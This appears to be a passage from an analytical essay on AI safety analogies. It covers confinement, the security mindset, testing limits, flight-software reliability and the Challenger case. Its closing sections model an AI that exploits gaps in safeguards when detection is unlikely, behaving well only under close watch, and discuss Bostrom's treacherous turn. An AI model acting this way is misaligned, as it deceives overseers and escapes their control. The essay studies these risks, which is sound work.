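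Yudkowsky ended this part of the argument by calling absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption". The phrase recalls his toll bridge, but the assumption has a different purpose. A bridge engineer who assumes ten times the expected traffic adds steel until the bridge can carry it. No safeguard could withstand an AI with absolute power, so the designer can examine only the AI's goals. He considered a design wrong if the AI would hurt people when nothing could stop it, however well its safeguards might work in practice.

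This is a useful way to find bad goals, but calling it conservative engineering is misleading because it provides no margin of strength. It also mixes different reasons for the same assumption. Yudkowsky said he assumed large jumps in intelligence partly because he thought them probable, but also for two reasons that aren't predictions: the assumption was cautious, and it discouraged people from building AI without understanding it.

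### Confinement, short circuits and cooperation

Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, combined the two kinds of analogy more fully. They proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", to develop systems with human-friendly values that provably survive self-improvement. They opposed trying to limit harm from AI by constraining its behaviour. Yet they also described Yampolskiy's plan for confining an AI, which treats confinement as a computer security problem. Under this plan, the AI must not exchange information with the outside world without authorisation, even through channels that nobody intended to create.

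One version of the plan allows only "safe questions", which have a fixed list of possible answers that people could check without the AI's help. Suppose a scientist has thought of two possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works, and needs three years to test each. If he chooses at random which to test first, he will have the cure after four and a half years on average. An honest AI that knows the answer reduces this to three years. The worst a hostile AI can do with its answer, however intelligent it is, is to make him test the wrong cure first, which increases the time to six years. Neither cure can be a trick that lets the AI escape, because the scientist devised both himself.

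This is a security argument because it limits the damage without assuming anything about the AI's motives. But it covers only one question at a time. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry any of about a million messages, so a long series of safe questions would give a hostile AI more room to influence people. Yampolskiy and Fox also pointed out that complete isolation is impossible, because even the tiny electrical currents in a computer affect its surroundings. Their worry is reasonable, since a program can make a computer transmit on mobile-phone frequencies by accessing memory in a particular pattern, as Arbital notes. Yampolskiy and Fox regarded confinement as a stopgap that might be useful until AI surpasses people.

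In their next section they set researchers a "grand challenge" of finding a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement. They argued that the mechanism could not be a rule or constraint, because a superintelligent agent could probably outwit any that people devised, so "the AI must want to cooperate". In the following paragraph they discussed faulty hardware and short circuits that might alter the AI after its design was complete. Soon after, they described the AI as a powerful agent that would help preserve its own goals.

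The AI appears first as an attacker, then as the victim of a short circuit, and then as an ally. The roles differ because these are AIs with different goals. An AI with bad goals will try to get around constraints, while one with good goals will help people protect it from damage. But an AI protects bad goals just as carefully as good ones.

Yampolskiy and Fox seem to confuse the two kinds of failure when they say that a single bug would "negate any safety guarantee". A bug can invalidate a proof without causing the system to fail. Many bugs matter only if something searches for them to exploit them, and the AI that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted would search for bugs to repair them. Their strict standard is appropriate for bugs in the AI's goals, which it might never recognise as errors, and for bugs that prevent it from repairing itself.

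They also objected to the idea that machines would be in an "adversarial position" and seek to dominate people. They thought the desire to dominate had evolved in humans and other animals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would simply use up the resources people need to live. They allowed that an AI of roughly human ability might find it useful to dominate people, since it would still need their help. So they thought an AI could attack the outside world without being hostile to the people in it.

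Their proposal for the present was closer to medical ethics than to engineering or security. Boards of experts would take the critic's role, reviewing research proposals with the power to restrict or ban those that might lead to general AI.

### The researcher as attacker

In 2013 Muehlhauser explicitly gave the researcher the attacker's role in a short MIRI blog post, *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. He took the term "security mindset" from Schneier, who used it for the habit of asking how a thing can be made to fail. People with this habit notice how they might steal from any shop they enter. Schneier's example was SmartWater, a liquid containing a code that identifies its owner. The owner paints it on valuables to prove that they are his. Schneier thought a better idea would be to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

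Muehlhauser complained that people writing about AI ethics or safety too often asked how a solution would work, when they should have asked how it would fail. His example was a proposed AI that would be very good at prediction and would only give people written answers. For any goal they named, it would choose an answer that it predicted would lead to that goal. Viliam Bur, a LessWrong contributor, imagined a patient asking this AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon and that this prediction is 99.999 percent reliable. It has predicted that the patient will kill himself on reading this, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

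The mistake is easy to see if one writes down what such an AI might maximise. It could give each possible answer a the score

P(disease gone | patient reads a) − c × cost(a),

where c is the importance of saving money. A treatment that costs $10,000 and works nine times in ten scores 0.9 minus a penalty for its cost. If the AI is certain of the patient's reaction, the fatal prediction scores 1 with no penalty, so it wins whatever c is. The score does not require the answer to be true when the patient reads it. It also does not require the patient to survive, because whoever wrote the goal took that for granted.

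In this example, Bur attacks the proposal, but the AI does not attack its constraints. It gives only written answers, as its makers intended, and accurately predicts the patient's behaviour. The danger Bur found comes from a strong search for the best-scoring answer. Requiring that the patient survive would exclude this answer but not, for example, one that frightens him into a cheap and crippling operation. A comment on Arbital uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for what such a search finds after someone rules out its previous answer.

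Yudkowsky later described another difference in how people look for such failures in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. An ordinary paranoid programmer looks for a better place to hide the password file, while a programmer with the security mindset is uneasy about having to assume that nobody can read it. Likewise, a good critic of Bur's imaginary AI would question the assumption that a short description of a goal can include everything people care about, rather than just adding the patient's survival to the goal.

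Muehlhauser ended by warning against "infinite" scepticism towards results that might help with "AI security, safety, reliability, or 'friendliness'". He listed these as if they were roughly the same thing, although a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Storing each bit three times would make Bur's AI more reliable, and sealing the computer would make it more secure, but the AI would still give the fatal answer through the authorised channel. The loose wording does little harm in this post, because a critic can ask how a design would fail in any of these respects, but it would be a serious mistake in a post about which remedy to choose.

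### No adversary in the machine, but one in the review

These texts are most coherent if one reads them as recommending that people build AI so that no adversary exists, but judge the design as if one did. Yudkowsky's objection to the "adversarial attitude" concerned how programmers should regard the AI. It gave them no reason to go easy on their own plans. The argument has roughly these premises:

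1. If an AI much more capable than people has harmful goals, they cannot rely on any constraint to hold it.
2. A strong search for whatever scores best by a goal will find mistakes in the goal that its makers missed.
3. People find more of these mistakes when they try to break a design than when they try to confirm that it works.
4. A mistake costs far less to correct on paper than in a powerful AI that is already running.

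If the constraints cannot hold, safety has to come from the AI's goals. If those goals probably contain mistakes, someone has to look for the mistakes first, and is likely to find more of them by searching as an attacker would.

The claim about constraints is plausible for an AI that can talk freely with people. Arbital adapts a saying of Schneier's into a scale of security that runs from your little brother, through major governments, to a superintelligence. It concludes that security against a superintelligence is unobtainable, and that people could not tell if they had it. A safety margin does not help if the attacker can go around it, just as doubling the height of a gate in a desert does not stop anyone who walks past it. But constraints may work on an AI that is not much more capable than people, or that can send out only a few bits. Arbital says that security against a superintelligence,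 if possible at all, might look like a machine that proves mathematical theorems and may output only twenty bits at fixed times. Such a machine could do few of the things people want AI for.

A search for the best way to meet a goal can expose mistakes in the goal. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested at a Singularity Institute conference that an AI would do science and create art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it observed, or storing it in less space by finding patterns. But such an AI could meet that goal far better by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and later reveal the key. A billion encrypted zeros look random and take up a billion bits, but once the AI has the key, it can store them in a few hundred. This example and Bur's show that the stated goals were wrong, but both assume an AI that maximises a fixed score, so they give less reason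 to expect the same failure in an AI that works differently or searches weakly.

Cryptographers have long experience of how badly people judge their own designs. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought even government agencies could not break. Years later he found it in textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking. Another favourite of beginners is to combine a message m with a short secret key k, repeated as often as necessary, by flipping the bits of m wherever k has a 1. The result looks random. But an attacker who can guess a stretch of the message as long as the key can combine it with the encrypted text and recover the key, because

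(m ⊕ k) ⊕ m = k.

According to Arbital, a beginner in cryptography pictures the attacker looking at the meaningless text and giving up. Adding complications may make a cipher weaker. The German Enigma machine gained an extra wheel, the reflector, which sent each letter back through the other wheels, so no letter could be encrypted as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain 20-letter phrase could therefore immediately rule out more than half of the wrong positions for it.

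A human critic is still a poor substitute for a superintelligence. He can show that a design is broken by finding a way to break it, but if he fails, a cleverer attacker might still succeed. He can also raise failures that would never happen. In computer security, people can often find out whether an attack works by running it, but nobody can run an attack on an AI that does not exist. Arbital recommends stating proposals mathematically where possible. When Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would seize its own reward signal, people could check this against the formal definition, and the designer of AIXI could not reply that he had meant something else. MIRI trained new researchers in this way by asking them to write a simple program that would do something useful, or destroy the world, if it ran on an infinitely powerful computer. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really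 do.

### Arbital's defence and what the review costs

Arbital gives three reasons for asking "How does this break?" about AI: the AI will apply powerful optimisation to its goals, most earlier proposals for making AI safe have failed to solve the whole problem, and nobody has built a smarter-than-human AI before. Only the optimisation resembles an adversary. The other two reasons would apply equally to the first bridge of a new kind if most earlier bridges had fallen down.

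A field with a poor record needs much harsher reviews, even if no adversary caused its failures. Suppose a review rejects 90 percent of bad designs and no good ones. If 95 percent of new bridge designs are good, only about one in 200 of those that pass will be bad. If only 5 percent of new ciphers are good, about two thirds of those that pass will be bad. This part of Arbital's defence is convincing, and one can therefore adopt the security mindset towards AI designs without accepting that AI is much like an intruder.

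The article also sets a rule of never ending up against a superhuman adversary. It says it is better to get an AI to work out the right action, or not to think about a dangerous subject at all, than to stop it from carrying out a harmful plan. It turns Yudkowsky's assumption of absolute power into the "Omni Test", a check of whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. An AI that fails is running a search that will harm people if it succeeds, and Arbital calls this a bug even if everyone expects the search to find nothing.

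A commenter on the page, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, agreed it was reasonable to assume that an AI built to maximise something might do so very well. But he argued that Yudkowsky often applied the security mindset before there was any intelligent adversary. He also distinguished two problems. People may build an AI to pursue one thing and regret it when they get exactly that, as in Bur's example, or they may train it to pursue one thing and get an AI that pursues another. He agreed that the second is a problem, but said the article had not shown why it was like a security problem.

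The reply on the page gave humans as an example. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, yet they have many other aims and usually need biology lessons to understand what evolution selected for. An AI whose training had similarly given it unintended goals might pretend to have the intended ones. That would make it a true adversary, even though its training was not designed to defeat anyone. The example shows that selection can produce aims other than the one selected for, but a single case is little evidence of how often a particular training method would do the same.

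The same commenter also objected that the costs and benefits of security work are different for AI. A company can usually compare the cost of extra security with the losses it expects from attacks. Proposals for controlling AI, he wrote, often had more basic defects. Some would work only if AI developed in an unlikely way, and others might make an AI a hundred times as expensive to run. Time spent protecting a design against exotic failures was time not spent making it usable, so researchers risked failure either way. To give the exotic failures priority, one would have to show that they were especially likely, especially easy to fix, or fatal if left unfixed.

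Whether it helps more to make a proposal safer or more practical depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose a proposal has a 10 percent chance of being practical enough for people to use and, if they use it, a 50 percent chance of being safe. Its overall chance of success is 5 percent. Raising the chance of safety to 75 percent increases this to 7.5 percent, while doubling the chance that it is practical increases it to 10 percent. But if the chance of safety is only 1 percent, the overall chance is 0.1 percent. Doubling the chance that the proposal is practical then raises the overall chance to 0.2 percent, while raising the chance of safety to 25 percent brings it to 2.5 percent.

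The commenter thought that the arguments for prioritizing exotic failures relied mostly on a fast takeoff, which he found implausible. He preferred not to be very conservative at first, and to adopt more of the security mindset once researchers knew which approaches could work at all. He guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. The plan is sensible only if AI improves slowly enough for people to change course before the first powerful AI arrives.

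The objection is stronger against Arbital's pass mark than against the practice of looking for flaws in designs. Asking how a design might fail takes little effort, and researchers can keep working on a design once they know its flaws. Rejecting every design that fails the Omni Test has a much larger drawback, since it may rule out systems that people could use safely while the systems' abilities are limited. Muehlhauser asked researchers only to look for possible failures and weigh them by their probability.

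## Spacecraft software and whether testing can show that an AI is safe

Engineers look for flaws on paper and also test what they build, and a bridge or an aircraft that passes its tests earns a good deal of trust. On 27 October 2013, five people argued over whether an AI could earn trust in the same way, at a meeting about the strategy of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worked there. The other three were friendly critics of MIRI. They were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist at Stanford who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

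### A robot sent to Mars

Muehlhauser's first example was autopilot software. Its developers need guarantees about what the program will and won't do, so they build it very differently from people who want to solve a problem with as little effort as possible. He thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised programs, which is not what people would build if they had thought about safety from the beginning.

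Muehlhauser later compared Friendly AI with a robot sent to Mars, where a failure is very expensive. The engineers test some parts statistically, prove that the system has certain properties, and add spare hardware to protect against errors caused by cosmic rays. He thought AI needed all of this and more, because a failure would be much worse. His example includes radiation but no attacker, so this is a reliability analogy.

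Yudkowsky accepted such comparisons as "intuition pumps" (examples that make an idea easier to grasp) for people who don't yet know what goes into verifying a computer chip or sending a probe to Mars. But he thought they understated the problem, because an AI might modify itself and would face a context change, meaning that it would act in conditions different from those in which people tested it. Muehlhauser agreed that AI was "a lot more difficult" and said he only wanted to illustrate a small part of the task.

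Steinhardt also disliked the analogy because the engineers could take advantage of the rover's extremely restrictive environment. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Much of the rover's safety rested on the assumption that no disturbance would exceed a certain size, and he doubted that the approach would carry over to more complicated settings. Muehlhauser replied that this only meant AI would take much more work. Steinhardt agreed, but he did not want the extra work to consist entirely of formal proofs. Amodei summed up the dispute as whether to respond to AI's complexity by trying harder to get proofs or by moving away from them and thinking in statistical terms.

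### How engineers check flight software

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he severely criticised how NASA judged the shuttle's rockets and engines, but he considered the checking of its software to be of the highest quality.

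The shuttle's computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code, which controlled the whole ascent and most of the descent. Programmers checked each new line, then each module, then larger and larger parts up to the complete system. A separate group then tested the finished software as if it were a customer, and took what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" towards the developers. When this group found an error, which had happened only about six times, NASA studied its origin carefully to prevent similar ones. The shuttle programme was therefore using adversarial review long before Muehlhauser recommended it for AI, even though nobody was trying to attack the shuttle.

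NASA relied on redundancy to handle hardware failures. Four identical computers ran the same program on the same sensor readings, and if one disagreed with the other three, the system dropped it. If a second failed, the crew would cut the mission short and land using the remaining two. A fifth computer held only the programs for ascent and descent. Any mistake in the shared program would affect all four main computers.

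Engineers used more mathematics on Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in August 2012. *Mars Code* (Holzmann, 2014) explained that the most critical software, which controlled the landing, would run only once, for a few minutes, and was hard to test in realistic conditions. The team wrote a short list of coding rules based on the causes of earlier software failures in space. Every night, four different programs scanned the code for likely errors. Across 145 reviews, colleagues made about 10,000 comments and the scanning programs produced about 30,000 reports. The team changed the code in response to 84 percent of the comments and reports. For the landing, the team wrote two different versions of the software instead of relying on copies of one.

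They also used a model checker, a program that searches through all the ways another program could run. Curiosity ran 120 tasks in parallel, and some mistakes show up only when the steps of different tasks happen in a particular order. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. An ordinary test tries one of these orders, while a model checker looks for any order that violates a stated requirement. Holzmann demonstrated this on an algorithm that had been published with a four-page summary of a proof that it was correct. The model checker found a sequence of steps that made the algorithm fail, and the whole process took about 12 seconds.

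The team applied model checking only to selected critical parts, such as the file system and the procedure that decides which computer takes control at startup. This fits Muehlhauser's description of a mixture of tests, proofs and spare parts. *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, by Groce, Havelund and colleagues, describes combining several techniques, including testing, to gain more confidence in NASA's flight software than standard testing could provide. None of these methods proves anything about Mars itself. As Muehlhauser said, engineers can verify the core of a program that makes decisions, but "they can't formally verify against the universe".

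### Thirty million trials

Yudkowsky accepted statistical evidence in some cases. He gave the example of a barrel from which each draw is independent and has the same chance of failure. If 1,000 draws all succeeded, he would fully trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

The standard calculation gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. It will pass n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 5 percent:

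(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees n trials without a failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a perfect record less than 5 percent of the time. After 1,000 trials, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. Yudkowsky's figure of 1 in 1,000 is closer to an average estimate. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002.

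Yudkowsky then imagined someone announcing, after a well-defined statistical calculation, that a superintelligence had a 90 percent chance of working. He would want to know why they hadn't made slightly more effort and reached 99.99999 percent. The formula shows how much effort this would take with tests alone:

| Chance of success to establish | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
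| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99999% | about 30 million |

Going from the first row to the last takes a million times as many trials, which is much more than a slight effort. Yudkowsky's remark makes more sense for a guarantee that comes from understanding how a system works. For instance, storing a few more copies of a bit makes an error far less likely.

Thirty million trials at one a minute would take 57 years. People can run many copies of a program at once, so the number alone is a serious obstacle for spacecraft but not for software. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the exact version of the formula, this shows only that the risk per flight was probably below 12 percent. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, and its working engineers nearer to 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there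 was still a 79 percent chance of 24 successes, so nobody could tell from the perfect record who was right.

A tester also has to restart the count of trials after changing the program, unless there is separate reason to think the change did no harm. This is a problem for an AI that rewrites itself, because the earlier trials were run on a version that no longer exists. For such changes, Yudkowsky still wanted something like the proofs he had proposed in 2006.

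But he also doubted that testing could establish even a 90 percent chance that a superintelligence would work, even though the table lists only 29 trials for 90 percent. His reason was that an AI might succeed 10,000 times in simulation and then act once in the real world, and that final case would not be a sample from the same population as the simulated ones.

### Tanks and clouds

The bound of 3/n applies to the average failure rate over the situations that came up in the tests. Suppose that in actual use a fraction w of situations are of a kind that never came up, while the rest resemble the tests. The system might fail in every one of the new situations, so the tester can only say that

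failure rate in use ≤ (1 − w)(3/n) + w.

If w is 1 percent, after 30 million perfect trials the failure rate in use could still be slightly over 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 10 million. Another 30 million trials of the same kind would make almost no difference.

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky illustrated context change with a well-known story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. The researchers had 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified all 100 remaining photos correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell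 cloudy days from sunny ones.

The researchers in the story did what a careful tester should. By the 3/n rule, 100 correct answers imply an error rate below about 3 percent. A network that was guessing would get 100 photos right about once in 10^30 attempts, so luck cannot explain the result. The network was very accurate on photos taken on those days, but the Pentagon's photos came from a different population.

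Yudkowsky warned that the story may be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. He added that failures of this type are a major practical concern for people who build neural networks. The story is therefore more useful for explaining the problem than for showing how often it happens.

### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's other example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Simple machines would learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build what the machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic goal. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as happy. If it did, a superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

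Hibbard (2006) replied in the mailing-list message *Re: Two draft papers* that the scenario was inconsistent because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to rule the world yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell them apart, and that the question was whether it would classify them as its makers wished.

In his example, an AI learns from 15 pictures. Three show smiles and count as good, and the rest show dogs, cats, boats and a car and count as bad. Years later it meets 18 new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces and some galaxies. The AI could group the smiley faces with the smiles or with the dogs, and either choice would fit all 15 original pictures. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort the new items without contradicting the old ones. A learning program will strongly favour some of these over others,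 but the new pictures don't show which one its makers intended.

Hibbard thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people generally do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had also replaced fixed, built-in recognition with continued learning. He was right that machines could learn such distinctions, and present-day language models can easily explain why a smiley face is not a happy person. But his answer assumes that the makers have managed to reward real agreement, and Yudkowsky suggested that a machine might instead produce tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

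Yudkowsky used the example again in 2013 to show how a good test record could mislead. Suppose an AI's real goal is to produce smiles, but its programmers don't know this. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy. The programmers watch it do so 10,000 times and conclude, correctly, that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000 under those conditions. Once it can make smiley faces directly, it no longer has a reason to make people happy.

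Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said it had a very brittle model of the world. They argued that it would have needed detailed knowledge of what makes people happy to make them smile in the first place, and they found it odd that such a machine would have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference all along and had achieved its goal before and after the change. He said the programmers had misunderstood because they had inferred its goal from its behaviour.

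Arbital's *Context disaster* describes the same kind of failure in an AI whose goal is to produce "happiness" under a faulty definition. Such an AI can fail without having become unstable, because the same way of making decisions leads to a new problem in a new context. The main difference from a worn bearing or a flipped bit is that an engineer who compared the AI before and after would find nothing broken.

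### The case for robustness

Steinhardt thought context change was an ordinary problem that any useful AI would have to solve long before it became superintelligent. The world is always changing. Google might move its website to a new address, and a program that relied on the old one would stop working. He argued that a system without some general ability to cope with change would never become dangerous. Yudkowsky granted that the problems were fundamentally similar, and said this was the only reason for any hope. But he expected many things to change at once when an AI went from below human intelligence to far above it.

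They also disagreed about the human brain. Steinhardt thought it was robust because no single part makes its decisions, so the rest would continue to work if one part were removed. Yudkowsky agreed that a system whose parts tolerate many kinds of damage will often tolerate some new kinds too, but he pointed to what happens when people leave the environment they evolved in and encounter high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that they don't go very far wrong. Both descriptions seem fair. People in modern cities can still reason and cooperate, but many eat in ways that damage their health, because they have a taste for sugar that served their ancestors well when there was far less of it.

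Steinhardt's view has some mathematical support. Suppose that no situation is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. Then the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests, and the bound becomes 3c/n. If c is 100, a tester who wants 99.99999 percent reliability needs three billion trials instead of 30 million. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as c grows. Testers can reduce c by including rare and strange situations, but they cannot include situations that nobody has thought of or that nobody can yet create, such as those open only to a superintelligence.

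He also objected to relying on logical methods instead. MIRI (2014), in its summary of the disagreements, recorded his opinion that these are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, while statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions. Yudkowsky replied that he did not want to prove theorems about the outside world, because ordinary formal logic fits it badly. Transistors suit such logic, so chip designers can use proofs. For an AI, he hoped to prove things about its reasoning, for example that it would keep revising its beliefs by approximately the right rules of probability, and to treat the outside world as uncertain.

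MIRI (2014) also published notes of a January 2014 conversation in which Steinhardt and Muehlhauser moved closer to agreement. Steinhardt said it was not "a slam-dunk" that people had to prove AI systems safe. He thought researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but that it was much harder to write a requirement that captures what people want. He preferred to start with present-day systems and work towards more complex ones, but admitted that methods for the easy cases might not suit the hard ones. Muehlhauser thought they often would not, because people could not simply test a self-improving AI, switch it off, adjust it and test it again.

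Muehlhauser proposed a compromise. His example was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system. Its developers had proved that it met its specification, and people could run ordinary, unproved software on top of it. An AI might similarly have a small decision-making core that people had proved correct, surrounded by vision and planning programs built in whatever way worked. This would answer much of Steinhardt's worry about scale, but as Muehlhauser said, people would still have to decide what values the AI should have.

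Looking inside an AI might also make up for the limits of testing. Yudkowsky said that if programmers could see why an AI had recognised the last 1,000 cats, they would rely less on the fact that it had recognised them. He thought that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, it would be because AIs were easier to understand from the inside. Amodei considered this the central point of their disagreement, since he expected more progress in understanding AIs than Yudkowsky did.

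Karnofsky objected that the discussion seemed to assume that someone would give an AI a goal and switch it on. He expected people to have many opportunities for testing and discovery first, and better tools for solving the hard problems. In MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too fast for people to use the better tools in time, and that an AI able to help greatly with these problems might itself be unsafe. He had told Steinhardt earlier that he did not expect a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, and that he would be much more optimistic if he did. This view is close to the single-attempt claim.

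### Does reality bite back?

Amodei suggested that many AIs that could otherwise end the world might fail harmlessly first. For example, an AI trained in a virtual world might make mistakes because of false assumptions about how the real world works. He thought an AI's safety might be somewhat correlated with whether it worked at all.

Yudkowsky agreed that this had kept people safe for sixty years, while AIs were too weak to do great harm. But he thought an AI could work very well without being safe. He accepted that a safe AI has to work, because an incompetent one cannot reliably help anybody.

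The disagreement depends on whether AIs with bad goals also tend to have false beliefs. Suppose half of all AI designs have dangerous goals. If false beliefs cause 80 percent of the dangerous designs to break down early, compared with 20 percent of the safe ones, then only 20 percent of the surviving designs are dangerous. If both kinds break down equally often, half of the competent designs that survive are still dangerous. Amodei gave a reason to think that carelessly built systems would have several faults at once, but no evidence about how strong the connection would be.

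To explain why he expected goals to be different, Yudkowsky asked, "does reality bite back?" An AI that believed things fall upwards would make wrong predictions, and its healthy parts could detect the error. If a cosmic ray made it revise all its beliefs in the wrong direction, it would soon stop functioning. But if 10 percent of its goals changed, the remaining 90 percent could not detect the error. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips can learn everything about the world without finding a fact that gives it a reason to want something else.

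Steinhardt answered that an AI could have a general goal that requires it to find out what its more specific goals should be. Any mistakes about the specific goals would then be false beliefs, which evidence could correct. Yudkowsky had proposed something like this in 2001, with an AI that would treat its goals as hypotheses. In 2013 he still thought it possible, but said that programmers would have to build it in explicitly. He guessed that finding the right general goal was 10 percent of the work, and that the other 90 percent was building the rest of the AI so that this goal stayed in effect as the AI improved itself.

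As an early example, Steinhardt described programs that watch an expert drive and infer how much the driver values smooth, bumpy or slippery roads. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had already sorted the roads into these types for the program. Steinhardt thought people would have a strong incentive to solve the general problem before anyone built a superhuman AI, though he knew of nobody working on it. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be working on it in 30 years either. This forecast was wrong, because within about a decade AI companies, including the one Amodei co-founded, were training their systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour.

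Steinhardt and Yudkowsky both thought that a very intelligent AI could predict people well without sharing their values. Steinhardt argued that to predict people, the AI would form a concept of their actual desires, perhaps as one of a thousand concepts about them, but that nothing would connect this concept to its own actions. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would need that concept. He thought that a concept of "what humans agree with", learned only for prediction, would include all the ways of fooling them.

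Yudkowsky's distinction is right about an AI on its own, but it leaves out the people around the AI, who can change its goals if it does something they dislike in a test. They can correct only the mistakes that appear while they are watching and can still intervene. The AI that wanted smiles made nobody unhappy during its tests, so the programmers saw nothing to correct.

### Doubt without an adversary

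These reasons for distrusting a good test record apply even when no one is trying to defeat the tests. In the story of the tanks, the clouds in the photographs misled the Army by accident. The AI that pursues smiles searches hard for ways to produce them, but it could pass its programmers' tests and still be unsafe without hiding anything from them or looking for gaps in the tests.

Challenger is a better-documented case than the tanks. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on several earlier flights hot gas had eroded them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through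 under its expected load, the bridge would have no safety factor, even though it had not collapsed.

NASA treated the earlier flights as evidence that the next would be safe, but nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight. Feynman compared this with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Unlike someone playing Russian roulette, though, NASA did not know the odds. Challenger took off on a much colder morning than any earlier shuttle, and the cold made the rubber slower to seal the joints. A ring failed, and all seven people on board died.

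The bridge and spacecraft analogies alone therefore give good reason to doubt that testing an AI in one set of conditions will show how it behaves in another. That doubt leads to the remedies Steinhardt favoured, which were to test in more varied conditions, build systems that tolerate surprises, and increase their power in small steps. These remedies assume that nothing will deliberately exploit what the tests missed. They would help much less with an AI that could recognise a test and behave differently in it, because it could recognise the more varied tests too.

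## Whether an AI would search for gaps in its own safeguards

Reliability and security analogies lead to different predictions about how an AI will get past its safeguards. If AI is like a bridge or a spacecraft, its errors occur regardless of where the safeguards are. A flipped bit or a misread instruction may cause harmful behavior, and whether a safeguard stops it is a matter of luck. If AI is like an intruder, it will try one route after another until something works, so its harmful behavior will be concentrated at the gaps.

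Suppose the safeguards block all but one in 1,000 of the routes to some kind of damage. A single blind error gets through with a probability of 0.1 percent. An AI that tries k routes at random gets through with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k,

which is 63 percent for 1,000 tries and more than 99 percent for 5,000. Repairs also have different effects. When engineers close a gap, they stop the blind errors that would have passed through it, and other errors stay as rare as before. An AI that searches will probably turn up at another gap.

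### Why a search needs no hostility

An AI needs no ill will to get past a safeguard, just as the program that found the master password by timing needed none. If the AI finds a way around the safeguard that serves its goal, it will use it unless the goal includes a reason not to. Omohundro argues similarly about self-protection and resources.

What counts against it matters a great deal. Let s be the AI's chance of completing a task by permitted means and g its chance if it uses a gap. Let d be the chance that someone notices, and c the penalty if they do. An AI that cares only about the task and the penalty will use the gap when

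g − dc > s.

Take s = 0.05, g = 0.6 and c = 1. If overseers always notice (d = 1), using the gap scores −0.4 and the AI behaves well. If they notice one time in ten (d = 0.1), using the gap scores 0.5 and the AI uses it. This AI would behave well in every closely watched test. If its goal instead counted the violation itself as a loss, whether or not anyone noticed, d would drop out of the formula and the AI would act the same way in both situations.

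### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a plan to keep an AI in a restricted environment, watch how it behaves and release it only if it is cooperative. The flaw is that an AI has reason to behave well in confinement whether its goals are good or bad, because it does better if people let it out. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for what may follow, when an AI that cooperated while it was weak stops cooperating once it is strong enough that nobody can prevent it from pursuing its real goal.

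In odds form, Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test is worth:

odds that the AI is safe, after the test = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe).

If a safe AI always passes a test and an unsafe one passes half the time, each independent test an AI passes doubles the odds that it is safe. But passing any number of tests leaves those odds unchanged if an unsafe AI would also pass every time because it knows what the testers want to see.

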